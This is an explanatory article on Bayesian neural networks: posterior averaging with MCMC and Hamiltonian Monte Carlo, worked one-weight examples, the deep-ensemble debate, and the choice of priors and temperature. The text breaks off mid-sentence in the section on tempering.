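# Bayesian neural networks: predicting with an average over many networks sampled by Markov chain Monte Carlo

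## Training as inference over the weights

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single fitted value for each. A neural network is a function, built from layers of simple units, that turns an input such as an image or a row of measurements into an output such as a class or a number. The function depends on adjustable numbers, which are the strengths of the connections between units and the biases, constants that the units add to their sums. Here "weights" means all of these numbers, w is the full list of them, and d is the length of the list.

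Ordinary training searches for one good list of weights. The Bayesian approach treats training as statistical inference, in which the data make some lists more probable than others. It then averages the predictions from all possible lists in proportion to their probability. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a network of useful size. Instead, researchers use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of simulation methods, to draw a finite number of networks at random with approximately the right probabilities, and then average their predictions.

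### A network as a probability model

Write f(x, w) for the output of a network with weights w on input x. In a small network with one layer of hidden units, unit j computes

hⱼ = tanh(aⱼ + Σᵢ uᵢⱼ xᵢ),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and the output is f = b + Σⱼ vⱼ hⱼ. The numbers a, u, b and v together make up w. Deeper networks repeat the first step, with the units of one layer serving as inputs to the next.

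A function of this kind gives one output per input, and inference needs more. It needs a probability for every value that the target (the quantity to predict) might take. In regression, where the target is a number, the usual assumption is that the observed target equals the network's output plus random noise. If the noise follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then

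p(y | x, w) = exp(−(y − f(x, w))² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²).

Targets close to the output get a high density, and the density falls on both sides. Radford Neal of the University of Toronto starts from this model in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* (1993). When σ is unknown, he gives it its own probability distribution and integrates it out.

Classification needs a different last step, because the target is one of several classes. The network has one output per class, o₁, o₂ and so on, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

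P(y = k | x, w) = exp(oₖ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ).

Outputs of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With only two classes, a single output o is enough, and the probability of the first class is 1 / (1 + exp(−o)) (Neal, *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2022 talk).

A training set D contains n examples, each an input with its observed target. If the targets are independent given the inputs and the weights w, their joint probability is the product of the n individual probabilities. This product, p(D | w), is called the likelihood. The data are fixed and w varies, so the likelihood measures how well each setting of the weights accounts for the observed targets.

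### Bayes' rule for weights

The likelihood alone does not give a probability for the weights. That takes a starting point, the prior p(w), which is the distribution over weights before anyone has seen the data. A common choice is an independent Gaussian for each weight, with mean zero and some standard deviation τ, so that moderate weights are more probable than huge ones. Bayes' rule then combines the two:

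p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

The left side is the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data. Weights have a high posterior density if they fit the data well and were not too improbable before the data were seen.

The denominator p(D) is the normalising constant, also called the evidence or the marginal likelihood. It is the integral of p(D | w) p(w) over all settings of the weights, and dividing by it makes the posterior integrate to one. It does not depend on w, so it does not affect the ratio of the posterior densities of any two settings.

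### A network with one weight

We can illustrate this by hand with a network that has a single weight w, f(x) = tanh(wx). The prior on w is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the noise has standard deviation 0.5, and the only observation is a target of y = 0.8 at x = 1. To replace the integral with a sum, we restrict w to the values −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and make their prior probabilities proportional to the Gaussian density at those points.

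For w = 1, the network's output is tanh(1) = 0.762, which misses the target by 0.038. The likelihood is proportional to exp(−0.038² / (2 × 0.5²)) = 0.997 and the prior to exp(−1²/2) = 0.607, and their product is 0.605. The other rows are calculated the same way. The table omits the two Gaussians' constant factors because they are the same in every row and cancel later.

| w | Output tanh(w) | Miss, 0.8 − tanh(w) | Likelihood factor | Prior factor | Product | Posterior probability |
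|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.762 | 1.562 | 0.0076 | 0.6065 | 0.00462 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.2780 | 1 | 0.2780 | 0.271 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.038 | 0.9971 | 0.6065 | 0.6047 | 0.589 |
| 2 | 0.964 | −0.164 | 0.9476 | 0.1353 | 0.1282 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.995 | −0.195 | 0.9267 | 0.0111 | 0.0103 | 0.010 |

The products add up to 1.026, which serves as the normalising constant. Dividing each product by this constant gives the last column.

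Before the observation, w = −1 and w = 1 were equally probable, at 0.257 each. Afterwards, the probability of w = −1 is almost zero and that of w = 1 has more than doubled. The observation does much less to distinguish between w = 1, 2 and 3. Because tanh flattens out, those three networks give similar outputs at x = 1 and their likelihoods lie within about 7 per cent of one another, so their posterior probabilities differ mostly because of the prior.

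### What ordinary training keeps

Ordinary training minimises a loss, a measure of error on the training set, and usually adds a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay, to prevent overfitting. An overfitted network reproduces chance features of its training data and does badly on new data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that, in typical cases, many weights grow large and nearly cancel one another to lower the training error slightly. A penalty proportional to |w|², the sum of the squared weights, discourages this because large weights add to it even when their effects cancel.

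This recipe is Bayes' rule in disguise. Take the logarithm of the posterior for the regression model with the Gaussian prior, and change the sign:

−log p(w | D) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, w))² / 2σ² + |w|² / 2τ² + constant.

The first term is the squared-error loss, up to a scale factor. The second is weight decay, with a coefficient of 1/(2τ²). (If the loss is the plain sum of squared errors, the coefficient becomes σ²/τ².) In classification, the first term is minus the sum of the log probabilities of the correct classes, which is the standard cross-entropy loss. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a paper on forecasting the El Niño climate cycle, gives the same derivation line by line. The weights that minimise the right-hand side maximise the posterior density, and the network with these weights is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) network.

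If w can be any number in the one-weight example, the best value without a penalty is w = 1.10, where the output is exactly 0.8. With the penalty, the best value is about 0.64, and the output drops to 0.57. On the five-point grid, w = 1 is best under both criteria, so training would keep that network and discard the other four, which together hold 41 per cent of the posterior probability.

For large modern networks, the equivalence is only approximate. Training may stop early or settle on a local peak of the posterior instead of the highest one. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, also points out that developers of large networks now mostly use "decoupled" weight decay, which breaks the classical Bayesian reading. Popular optimisers rescale the gradient separately for each weight. Decoupled decay bypasses this rescaling and shrinks every weight by a small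 fraction at each step, so training no longer descends the sum of loss and penalty. The MAP network is therefore an idealisation of the trained network, though it is still the right one to compare with the full posterior.

### The posterior average

Bayesian prediction keeps the whole posterior. For a new input x′ the probability of a target y′ is

p(y′ | x′, D) = ∫ p(y′ | x′, w) p(w | D) dw.

This is the posterior average, in which each possible network's prediction counts in proportion to the posterior probability of its weights. In classification, we average the class probabilities. In regression, the formula gives a full distribution for the target, and the single prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average output, ∫ f(x′, w) p(w | D) dw.

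On the grid the integral is again a sum. At x = 1 the average output is

0.005 × (−0.762) + 0.271 × 0 + 0.589 × 0.762 + 0.125 × 0.964 + 0.010 × 0.995 ≈ 0.576,

against 0.762 for the MAP network. Most of the difference comes from w = 0, a network with a constant output of zero that one noisy observation has not ruled out.

Bayesian prediction averages the networks' predictions, not their weights. In the example, the mean weight is 0.865, and a network with that weight outputs 0.699, which differs from both the posterior average and the MAP prediction. In larger networks, averaging the weights can fail altogether. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the function, and a network with the average of the two lists as its weights may compute a very different function.

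The table method does not scale. Neal's 2022 talk includes an image classifier with 239,370 weights, which is small by present standards. With five values for each weight, the table would have 5²³⁹³⁷⁰ rows, a number with more than 167,000 digits. Calculus does not help either, because the integral has no closed form for neural networks. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) identifies the normalising constant as the key obstacle, because it is an integral over all possible settings of the weights.

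There is a way around the constant, however. In the example, w = 1 is 0.605/0.278 ≈ 2.2 times as probable as w = 0, and this holds whether or not anybody adds up the column. Ratios of this kind cost only two evaluations of likelihood times prior, and they are enough to build a random process that visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. If such a process delivers S sampled networks, with weights w₁ to w_S, the integral gives way to a plain mean, which *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) writes in the now standard form:

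p(y′ | x′, D) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y′ | x′, wₛ).

The posterior probabilities no longer appear in the formula because more probable networks are drawn more often. Increasing the number of draws S takes more computing time and makes the mean a more accurate estimate of the average over the posterior. It doesn't change the posterior itself, which depends on the training data, including the number of examples n.

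### Early work

The first practical Bayesian treatments of neural networks approximated the posterior with a Gaussian instead of sampling from it. Buntine and Weigend did this in 1991, as did MacKay in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992). The method finds a peak of the posterior and centres a Gaussian there, with its width set by the curvature of the log density at the peak. MacKay used this approximation to put error bars on a network's outputs and to estimate the evidence p(D), which he used to compare models. The evidence automatically penalises overflexible networks because they spread their prior probability over many data sets that never occurred. In a companion paper, *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (1992), MacKay argued that a classifier's output should be averaged over the posterior. A simple approximation to that average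 made the most probable network's outputs less extreme and improved its performance.

Neal objected that a Gaussian around one peak poorly approximates a posterior with many peaks and odd shapes. His April 1992 technical report, *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method*, proposed drawing networks from the actual posterior by simulation. The method came from physics and is now usually called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Its attraction was that a long enough run could bring the predictions as close as desired to the true posterior average.

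In the 1993 conference paper, Neal tested the idea on MacKay's problem of predicting a robot arm's position from two joint angles, with 200 noisy training examples. The network had 16 hidden units and 82 weights. One run took about four hours on a computer of the time. Neal discarded the first 250 networks of the chain as too dependent on the starting point and averaged the outputs of the last 250. The squared error on 200 test cases was 0.00559, slightly lower than any he got from conventional training. If that error sums over the two output coordinates, noise in the data accounts for about 0.005 of it, so the margin could hardly have been large.

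Perhaps the more useful result was that the Bayesian run needed no validation set, the data that conventional training holds back to decide when to stop or how strong the weight decay should be. The simulation found the equivalent of the decay constants as it ran. For his comparison, Neal had to take these constants from the Bayesian runs because good ones would have been hard to find otherwise. The sampled networks also disagreed more with one another on inputs outside the region of the training data, as they should if their disagreement is to measure uncertainty.

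Neal's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (listed by him under 1994 and later cited as 1995), extended this to several synthetic and real data sets and appeared in revised form as a book in 1996. He showed that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo outperforms methods that move through weight space in small random steps. He also got good results from large networks on small data sets, despite the common advice to keep a network small when data are scarce. Neal acknowledges that a prior over weights has no obvious relation to what anyone knows about the problem, and that integrating over the posterior takes a great deal of computation. The computational difficulty has eased since then. The tests that Sommer and Rügamer collected in 2026 include a sampler running on an image classifier with 73 million weights.

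## Why predict with an average instead of one fitted network

In the one-weight example, the MAP network predicts 0.76 at x = 1 and the posterior average predicts 0.58. At x = 3, far from the only observation, they predict 0.995 and 0.72. As before, the gap comes mostly from the zero-output network w = 0, which has 27 per cent of the posterior probability. The three networks with positive weights all output about 1 at x = 3 and together have 72 per cent, and w = −1 has the small remainder. Predicting with the MAP network alone leaves out w = 0, although the data have not ruled it out.

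None of the five networks outputs 0.72 at x = 3, which is an average of outputs that are either about 1 or 0. The full predictive distribution is more informative than this mean. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the probability of a negative target at x = 3 is 2.3 per cent under the MAP network and 16 per cent under the posterior average. If a negative target would have serious consequences, this difference matters more than the shift in the mean.

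Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, did a similar calculation for larger networks. In place of the five-point grid, they used 200,000 random weight settings for the inner layers, and they integrated over the last layer's weights with an exact formula. In some cases with 10 inputs, up to 98 per cent of the settings had a posterior probability above one in a million, compared with five in a million if all settings were equally probable. In others, a single setting had most of the probability. They also constructed 1,000 settings that fitted the training data equally well but could still give clearly different predictions for a new input.

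Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, point out that a single fitted network predicts nearly the same as the average if the posterior has one sharp peak and the predictions hardly vary across it. They argue that modern networks usually do not meet these conditions, because many different solutions fit the data equally well.

### The average has the lowest expected log loss

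Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, or density, that a forecast assigned to the observed target. Its mean over held-out data is the negative of the log predictive density, so lower is better.

Suppose that the prior and the likelihood are right. The true weights are then a random draw from the prior, and the noise follows the assumed distribution. Once we have seen the data D, the new target at x′ follows the posterior average, which we can shorten to p̄(y). If a forecaster announces some other distribution q(y), the expected extra loss is

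E[−log q(y)] − E[−log p̄(y)] = −∫ p̄(y) log(q(y)/p̄(y)) dy.

For every positive number z, log z ≤ z − 1. The right-hand side is therefore at least

−∫ p̄(y) (q(y)/p̄(y) − 1) dy = −∫ q(y) dy + ∫ p̄(y) dy = −1 + 1 = 0,

and it equals zero only if q and p̄ are the same distribution. No forecast beats the posterior average in expectation, and this includes the forecast of the MAP network. Statisticians call the extra loss the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p̄ to q. The result goes back to Aitchison in 1975, as *Bayes Extended Estimators for Curved Exponential Families* (2019) recounts. In the example at x = 3, the expected log loss is 1.30 for the MAP network and 1.02 for the average.

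How much averaging helps depends on what we want to predict. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) studies repeated yes-or-no events with an unknown probability. The posterior mean of that probability is enough to predict the next event, but not several events together. If four components each have a known failure probability of 0.1, they all fail with probability 0.0001. If their shared failure probability is instead equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, its mean is still 0.1, but the chance that all four fail rises to about 0.00065.

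The same thing happens in the one-weight example, where the posterior average gives a 7 per cent probability that two new targets at x = 3 are both negative. Squaring the 16 per cent probability for one target would give only 2.5 per cent, which is too low because both targets come from the same unknown network.

The proof assumes that the true function was drawn from a Gaussian prior over weights, which hardly anyone believes. We can also take the expectation under the forecaster's own beliefs, and the posterior average is then always the best forecast given those beliefs. But this guarantees nothing about real test data, where the average may not be the best forecast if the model is wrong.

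In some simple problems, averaging predicts better than a single estimate even without a correct prior. *Adaptive Bayesian Predictive Inference in High-dimensional Regression* (2023) calls plugging in a single estimate "tempting, but deceiving". For a Gaussian target with an unknown mean, averaging under a uniform prior has a lower expected loss than plugging in the best-fitting mean, whatever the true mean is. With three or more unknown means, another prior does even better, so the choice of prior still matters.

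Averaging improves predictions only slightly for conventional models with few parameters and many data. *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (2007) uses an expansion of the expected extra loss for a model with d parameters and n observations. The leading term is d/(2n) both for averages and for forecasts from one good estimate, and only the smaller terms differ. The expansion does not apply to a network with far more weights than training examples.

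### What averaging guarantees when the model is wrong

A second argument needs no assumption about the prior, the likelihood or the origin of the networks. Suppose that S networks give the observed target the probabilities p₁ to p_S. The function −log is convex, which means that its curve never rises above a straight line between two of its points. Jensen's inequality then gives

−log((1/S) Σₛ pₛ) ≤ (1/S) Σₛ (−log pₛ).

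The left side is the log loss of the average, and the right side is the mean log loss of its members. The inequality holds for every target, even with unequal weights, as long as they add up to one. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) gives the general version for any convex loss. The loss of the average is at most the mean loss of its members, so it is never higher than the loss of the worst member.

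With squared error we can say exactly how much the average gains. Let f̄ be the mean of the outputs f₁ to f_S, and write y − fₛ as (y − f̄) + (f̄ − fₛ). If we square this and take the mean over the networks, the cross term vanishes because the deviations f̄ − fₛ add up to zero. What remains is

(1/S) Σₛ (y − fₛ)² = (y − f̄)² + (1/S) Σₛ (fₛ − f̄)².

The squared error of the averaged prediction equals the networks' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. Averaging therefore reduces error more when the networks disagree more, and not at all when they agree perfectly. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) uses the corresponding identity for the Brier score, the squared error of a classifier's probabilities.

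The guarantee compares the average only with the mean loss of the members, so a single network can still have a lower loss than the average. At the training point of the one-weight example, the posterior-weighted mean squared error of the five networks is 0.189. The average output has an error of 0.050, and the difference of 0.139 is the variance of the networks' outputs. The MAP network's error at the same point is only 0.0015, as we would expect, because it was trained to fit this point.

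The average can also be less accurate than the MAP network on new inputs. At x = 3, the MAP network is closer to the truth if the true weight is 1, 2 or 3, and these weights together have a posterior probability of 72 per cent. The average is closer only in the other 28 per cent, but by so much that its expected squared error is lower. The MAP network can therefore easily have the lower error on a particular test set.

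Even the weaker guarantee does not hold for accuracy, the share of correct classifications, because classification error is not a convex loss. Suppose there are two classes, and three networks give the true class of an image probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10. Two of the networks classify the image correctly. The average of all three gives the true class 0.37 and so misclassifies the image, although its log loss of 0.99 is below the networks' mean log loss of 1.22.

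An average over several networks should also be compared with one larger network, since a team that has the computing power to train several networks can often train a bigger one instead. Jensen's inequality does not cover this comparison. In 2022 tests on small photographs, Abe and colleagues found that one larger network matched the Brier score of an average over four smaller ones.

### Noise in the data and uncertainty about the weights

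A prediction can be uncertain because the data are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because we do not know the right weights (epistemic uncertainty). More training examples usually reduce the uncertainty about the weights but not the noise, which would remain even if we knew the true function.

In regression, the variance of the posterior average splits neatly into these two parts:

total variance = mean noise variance + variance of the networks' outputs.

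In the example, the noise variance is 0.25 everywhere. The second part, the variance between the five networks' outputs, is zero at x = 0, where all five output zero. It is 0.139 at x = 1 and 0.209 at x = 3. The MAP network gives a variance of 0.25 at all three inputs, since the second part is always zero for a single network.

Classification needs a different measure of spread. The usual choice is the entropy H, minus the sum of each class probability times its logarithm, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally probable. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) applies the standard split to networks sampled by MCMC:

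H(average prediction) = mean of H(each network's prediction) + disagreement.

The first term on the right estimates the ambiguity of the data. The disagreement measures how much we would learn about the target by finding out which sampled network was right.

If two networks both give two classes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, their average has an entropy of 0.69, all of which counts as noise. If instead one network is certain of the first class and the other is certain of the second, the average and its entropy are the same, but all of the entropy comes from disagreement between the networks. More labelled examples would probably help in the second case but not in the first. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) stresses that ordinary calibration checks cannot separate such cases, because they test only the total uncertainty.

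We should not take the split too literally. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the disagreement term only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove, and that this estimate can be far off. For example, networks that all share a wrong assumption may agree with one another and still be wrong.

### How overconfident networks can have a calibrated average

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about 65 per cent of the predictions it makes with 65 per cent probability are correct. Trained networks are often overconfident. Wilson and Izmailov attribute this to using a single network, which ignores how much its predictions differ from those of the other networks that fit the data.

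Take three networks, two classes and 100 test images. Each network gives 95 per cent to the class it favours, and on every image two networks favour one class and the third favours the other. The average probability of the majority's class is

(0.95 + 0.95 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.65.

Suppose the majority is right on 65 of the images. The average is then perfectly calibrated, but the individual networks are overconfident. Together they make 65 × 2 + 35 × 1 = 165 correct choices out of 300, so a typical network is 95 per cent confident and right 55 per cent of the time.

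We chose 65 images so that the average's confidence would match its accuracy. Had the majority been right on 90, the average would have been underconfident, and with 50 it would still have been overconfident. Averaging pulls the probabilities towards the middle wherever the networks disagree, but not necessarily by the right amount. The amount would be right if the prior and likelihood were correct, because p̄ would then be the actual distribution of the target given the data. Whether it is right for real networks is an open question, and Fisher and Marzouk warn that even the exact posterior average may be poorly calibrated.

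### Averaged weights and single draws

Averaging predictions over the posterior is different from averaging the weights, which takes less computation but can fail even in a network with a single hidden unit and output v tanh(ux). The settings u = v = 1 and u = v = −1 both compute tanh(x), but averaging them gives u = v = 0, a network that outputs zero for every input.

Averaging the weights of several networks can work if the weights lie close together. Over a small region the output is roughly a linear function of the weights, and for a linear function the output at the mean weights equals the mean output. Stochastic weight averaging uses this by averaging the weights from successive stages of a training run. As Wilson and Izmailov explain, the result can replace a group of neighbouring networks while needing only the computation of one. The averaged network cannot represent solutions in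 separate modes.

Another shortcut is to draw one network at random from the posterior and use its prediction. The draw is a fair sample, but it throws away the averaging. At x = 3 in the example, we can compare the options by their expected squared distance from the true network's output, with the true weight following the posterior:

| Prediction at x = 3 | Output | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
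| Posterior average | 0.717 | 0.209 |
| Network with the mean weight | 0.989 | 0.283 |
| MAP network | 0.995 | 0.286 |
| One random posterior draw | varies | 0.418 |

The random draw has exactly twice the error of the average because the draw and the true network vary independently around the same mean, so their variances add. A single sampled network therefore predicts worse here than the MAP network, and the sampled networks become useful only when we average several.

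### Deep ensembles

The most popular rival to the posterior average is the deep ensemble, which *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. The method trains several networks with the same architecture (five by default in the paper), each from a new random start and with the training examples in a new random order, and averages their predictions with equal weight. Every network is trained on the full training set. In the paper's experiments, training each network on a random resample of the data instead made the results worse, probably because such a resample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples.

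Jensen's inequality applies to a deep ensemble, like any other average, but the proof of optimality applies only if the ensemble approximates the posterior. Researchers have disputed for years whether it does, and whether we should therefore call it Bayesian.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treated ensembles as a non-Bayesian method. In their account, a Bayesian average assumes that one of the candidate networks is true and combines them only because the data have not yet identified which one. An ensemble combines networks to get a more powerful model, which may be an advantage if none of the candidates is true.

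Wilson and Izmailov reject this distinction. With more data, they argue, the separately trained networks converge on the same solution, just as the posterior does. Their later essay, *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2021), argues that every Bayesian method for deep networks is approximate, so methods should be judged by how close they come to the posterior average. Practitioners usually have enough compute for only 10 to 100 networks, so these should lie in regions with a lot of posterior probability and compute different functions. Repeated training tends to find such networks, whereas samples from a Gaussian around one mode are nearly copies of one another.

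To support this, the essay compares several methods with a long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on a small regression problem. Adding networks to the deep ensemble brought its predictions closer to those of HMC, while taking more samples from a Gaussian approximation left its predictions about as far away as before. The essay also cites a 2021 test on distorted photographs, in which ensembles matched the HMC predictions about as well as mini-batch samplers did.

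Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, reach the opposite conclusion, that a deep ensemble is "not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense of the word". They analyse idealised training that follows the slope of the loss downhill without noise. Each run ends in a local minimum, and the probability of reaching a particular minimum equals the probability that the random start lies in its basin, the region from which the downhill path leads to that minimum. If a minimum's basin catches 80 per cent of the starts but the region around it holds only 30 per cent of the posterior probability, even an infinitely large ensemble would give it a weight of 80 per cent.

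An ensemble also misses the spread of the posterior within each basin. In the one-weight example, if w can be any number, the penalised loss has a single minimum at about 0.64. Every training run ends there, so all members of the ensemble make the same predictions, however many there are.

Wilson and Izmailov concede that ensembles do not converge to the posterior average as they grow, and that ensembles make little sense for a posterior with one mode. They reply that the usual Gaussian approximations do not converge either, although these are commonly called Bayesian, and that the posteriors of real networks have many modes. They propose fitting a Gaussian around each trained network and sampling from it to account for the spread within basins.

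Wild and colleagues found that the theoretical defect of plain ensembles hardly showed in practice. They added noise to the training steps, which makes the distribution of the networks converge to the posterior, and compared this variant and one other with plain ensembles on eight regression data sets. No method was consistently best. They suspect that there are too few networks for the difference to appear. In a toy problem with 2,000 minima and 20 networks, 16 networks each ended up alone in a minimum, and the noise barely moved them.

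Much of the disagreement is over whether to call ensembles "Bayesian". Some researchers have looked for assumptions that would justify the term. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) gives conditions under which an ensemble counts as approximate inference, and *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) links ensembles to empirical Bayes, in which the data help determine the prior. Neither side disputes that an ensemble's weighting depends on where training starts, or that its predictions can still be close to the posterior average.

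As an ensemble grows, its average approaches a limit that depends on the random starts, whereas a longer run of an exact MCMC method approaches the posterior average. Sommer and Rügamer agree with Wild and colleagues that ensembles are valid approximations to the posterior only in special cases. They still recommend training one because its members are good starting points for the MCMC chains.

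## Choosing the likelihood, the prior and the temperature

A long enough run of an exact MCMC method approximates the posterior average as closely as we like, but if the model is poor, that average will be poor too. The posterior depends on our choice of likelihood, prior and temperature, a number that can sharpen or flatten the posterior. In theory, the temperature is unnecessary if the prior and likelihood are right, because the posterior average is then already the best forecast. In practice, lowering the temperature has often improved predictions, and researchers have argued about the reason since 2020.

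In regression, we can set the noise standard deviation σ of the Gaussian likelihood. A small σ forces the function through the training points, while a large σ allows deviations from them to be explained as noise. The softmax likelihood for classification has no such setting. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, point out that we might therefore use the same classifier whether we know that some labels are wrong or that all are right, even though the two cases call for different fits.

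### What the scale of a Gaussian prior does

The usual prior puts an independent Gaussian on each weight, which leaves only the standard deviations to choose. In a network with one hidden layer, the standard deviation of the input weights has a different effect from that of the output weights.

A hidden unit tanh(a + ux) rises or falls around the point x = −a/u, with about three quarters of the change occurring within 1/|u| of that point. If the input weights have standard deviation σᵤ = 1, a typical unit changes slowly and the sum of many units is a gentle curve. With σᵤ = 5, a typical unit makes the same change in a fifth of the distance, so the function has many more bends. Neal illustrates this in his 2022 talk with functions drawn from networks of 1,000 hidden units. The standard deviation of the output weights, σᵥ, sets the height of the curve.

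### Wide networks and Gaussian processes

The height also depends on the number of hidden units, N. Under the prior, the terms of the output f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ hⱼ(x) are uncorrelated and have mean zero, so their variances add:

Var f(x) = σ_b² + N σᵥ² E[h(x)²].

If σᵥ stays the same while N grows from 1 to 10,000, the hidden units' contribution to the output becomes 100 times as large. Neal prevents this by setting σᵥ = ω/√N for some fixed ω. The output's variance is then σ_b² + ω² E[h(x)²] at any width. With ω = 1, the output weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 in a network of 100 units and 0.01 in one of 10,000.

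This scaling also gives the prior over functions a simple limit. The output is a sum of many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian as N grows. The same holds jointly for the outputs at any finite set of inputs. A distribution over functions with this property is a Gaussian process, and its covariance here is

Cov(f(x), f(x′)) = σ_b² + ω² E[h(x) h(x′)],

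where the expectation is over the input weights and bias of one hidden unit. Neal published the result in his thesis, and later work extended it to networks with several hidden layers.

In the limit of a wide network with this prior, hidden units with a smooth activation function such as tanh produce smooth functions, because the correlation between the outputs at two nearby inputs falls with the square of their distance. With a step function, the correlation falls in proportion to the distance, and the functions are as jagged as Brownian motion. In both cases every output weight shrinks to zero, so no single hidden unit matters. If the network has several outputs, they are independent, so the prior cannot express the belief that a feature useful for recognising one class will help with another. If we can calculate the covariance, we can do the inference directly with matrix operations, without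 any network.

Neal also considered priors with heavier tails, which avoid some of these limitations. A sum of N independent Cauchy variables is N times as wide as one of them, so in a network with N hidden units, Cauchy output weights need a scale proportional to 1/N instead of the 1/√N used for Gaussian weights. A few output weights remain large however wide the network becomes, and their hidden units can act as features that several outputs share. Nobody has a feasible way to do inference directly with the infinite-width limit, so these priors require actual networks.

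Gaussian weights can also produce heavy-tailed outputs. According to *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024), the tails become heavier as the number of layers grows. The Gaussian limit therefore describes wide, shallow networks better than narrow, deep ones.

### Priors whose scales are inferred

We rarely know in advance how wiggly the function should be. Neal therefore treats σᵤ as unknown, gives it a prior that spans a few orders of magnitude, and samples it along with the weights. Statisticians call such a quantity a hyperparameter and a prior layered this way a hierarchical prior.

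Automatic relevance determination goes further and gives each input its own scale. For the weight uᵢⱼ from input i to hidden unit j, the prior is

uᵢⱼ ~ Gaussian(0, σᵢ²),
1/σᵢ² ~ gamma with mean 1/σ∗²,
1/σ∗² ~ gamma,

where the gamma is a distribution over positive numbers. If σᵢ is small, the network largely ignores input i. The top-level scale σ∗ is common to all inputs, so what the sampler learns about some of them informs its expectations about the rest.

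We can see how the data set these scales by looking at one input. Suppose that 1/σᵢ² has a gamma prior with shape k and mean m. Given the N weights from this input, Bayes' rule yields another gamma distribution, with mean

(k + N/2) / (k/m + Σⱼ uᵢⱼ²/2).

With k = 0.5, m = 1 and 100 hidden units, the mean of 1/σᵢ² is 1 for an input whose weights all have size 1. For a second input, whose weights all have size 0.1, the mean is 50.5, which corresponds to a σᵢ of about 0.14. The weight decay coefficient, 1/(2σᵢ²), is therefore about 0.5 for the first input and 25 for the second. An input that does not help the fit gets small weights, which lower its σᵢ, and the lower σᵢ pulls the weights even closer to zero.

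Neal used scales of this kind to predict whether a molecule would produce a biological response. He had 1,776 input features and only 3,000 training examples. The features fell into six groups with different properties, so he inferred the relevance of each group as well as of each input within it.

### How much the prior matters in tests

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, compared three priors using HMC on the full training set. Their network, a CNN-LSTM with convolutional and recurrent layers, classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. For each prior, they averaged the predictions of 80 networks from a single chain.

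| Prior | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log predictive density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.866 | 0.029 | −0.311 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 0.863 | 0.025 | −0.317 |
| Logistic | 0.869 | 0.024 | −0.304 |

The Gaussian prior and the heavier-tailed logistic prior both had a variance of 1/40. The mixture prior combined Gaussians with variances of 1/40 and 1/160. The logistic prior did slightly better than the others on all three measures. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.002 on the 25,000 reviews of the standard test set, and using a single chain adds some further error.

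The scale of the Gaussian prior mattered little over a wide range. Izmailov and colleagues varied it on IMDB and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and averaged 40 networks for each setting. Very small variances made the predictions worse because they held the weights too close to zero. Large variances did little harm. At every scale tested, the average beat a conventionally trained network.

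They suggest this tolerance arises because a classifier with large weights gives probabilities close to 0 or 1, so making the weights even larger hardly changes its output. It can also fit the training labels, so the data are consistent with a prior that favours confident networks. Each sampled network is then overconfident, but the networks disagree, so their average can still be well calibrated. For some CIFAR-10 photographs, the probability of the correct class went back and forth between nearly 1 and nearly 0 along the chain.

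Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture affects the prior over functions more than the distribution of the weights does. Their evidence comes from only a few priors, all with independent weights centred on zero.

### Tempering the posterior

The tempered posterior raises the product of likelihood and prior to the power 1/T:

p_T(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) p(w))^(1/T).

At T = 1 this is the exact posterior. Values below 1 give a "cold" posterior, which concentrates around its peaks, and as T approaches zero all the probability goes to the MAP network. A common variant tempers only the likelihood:

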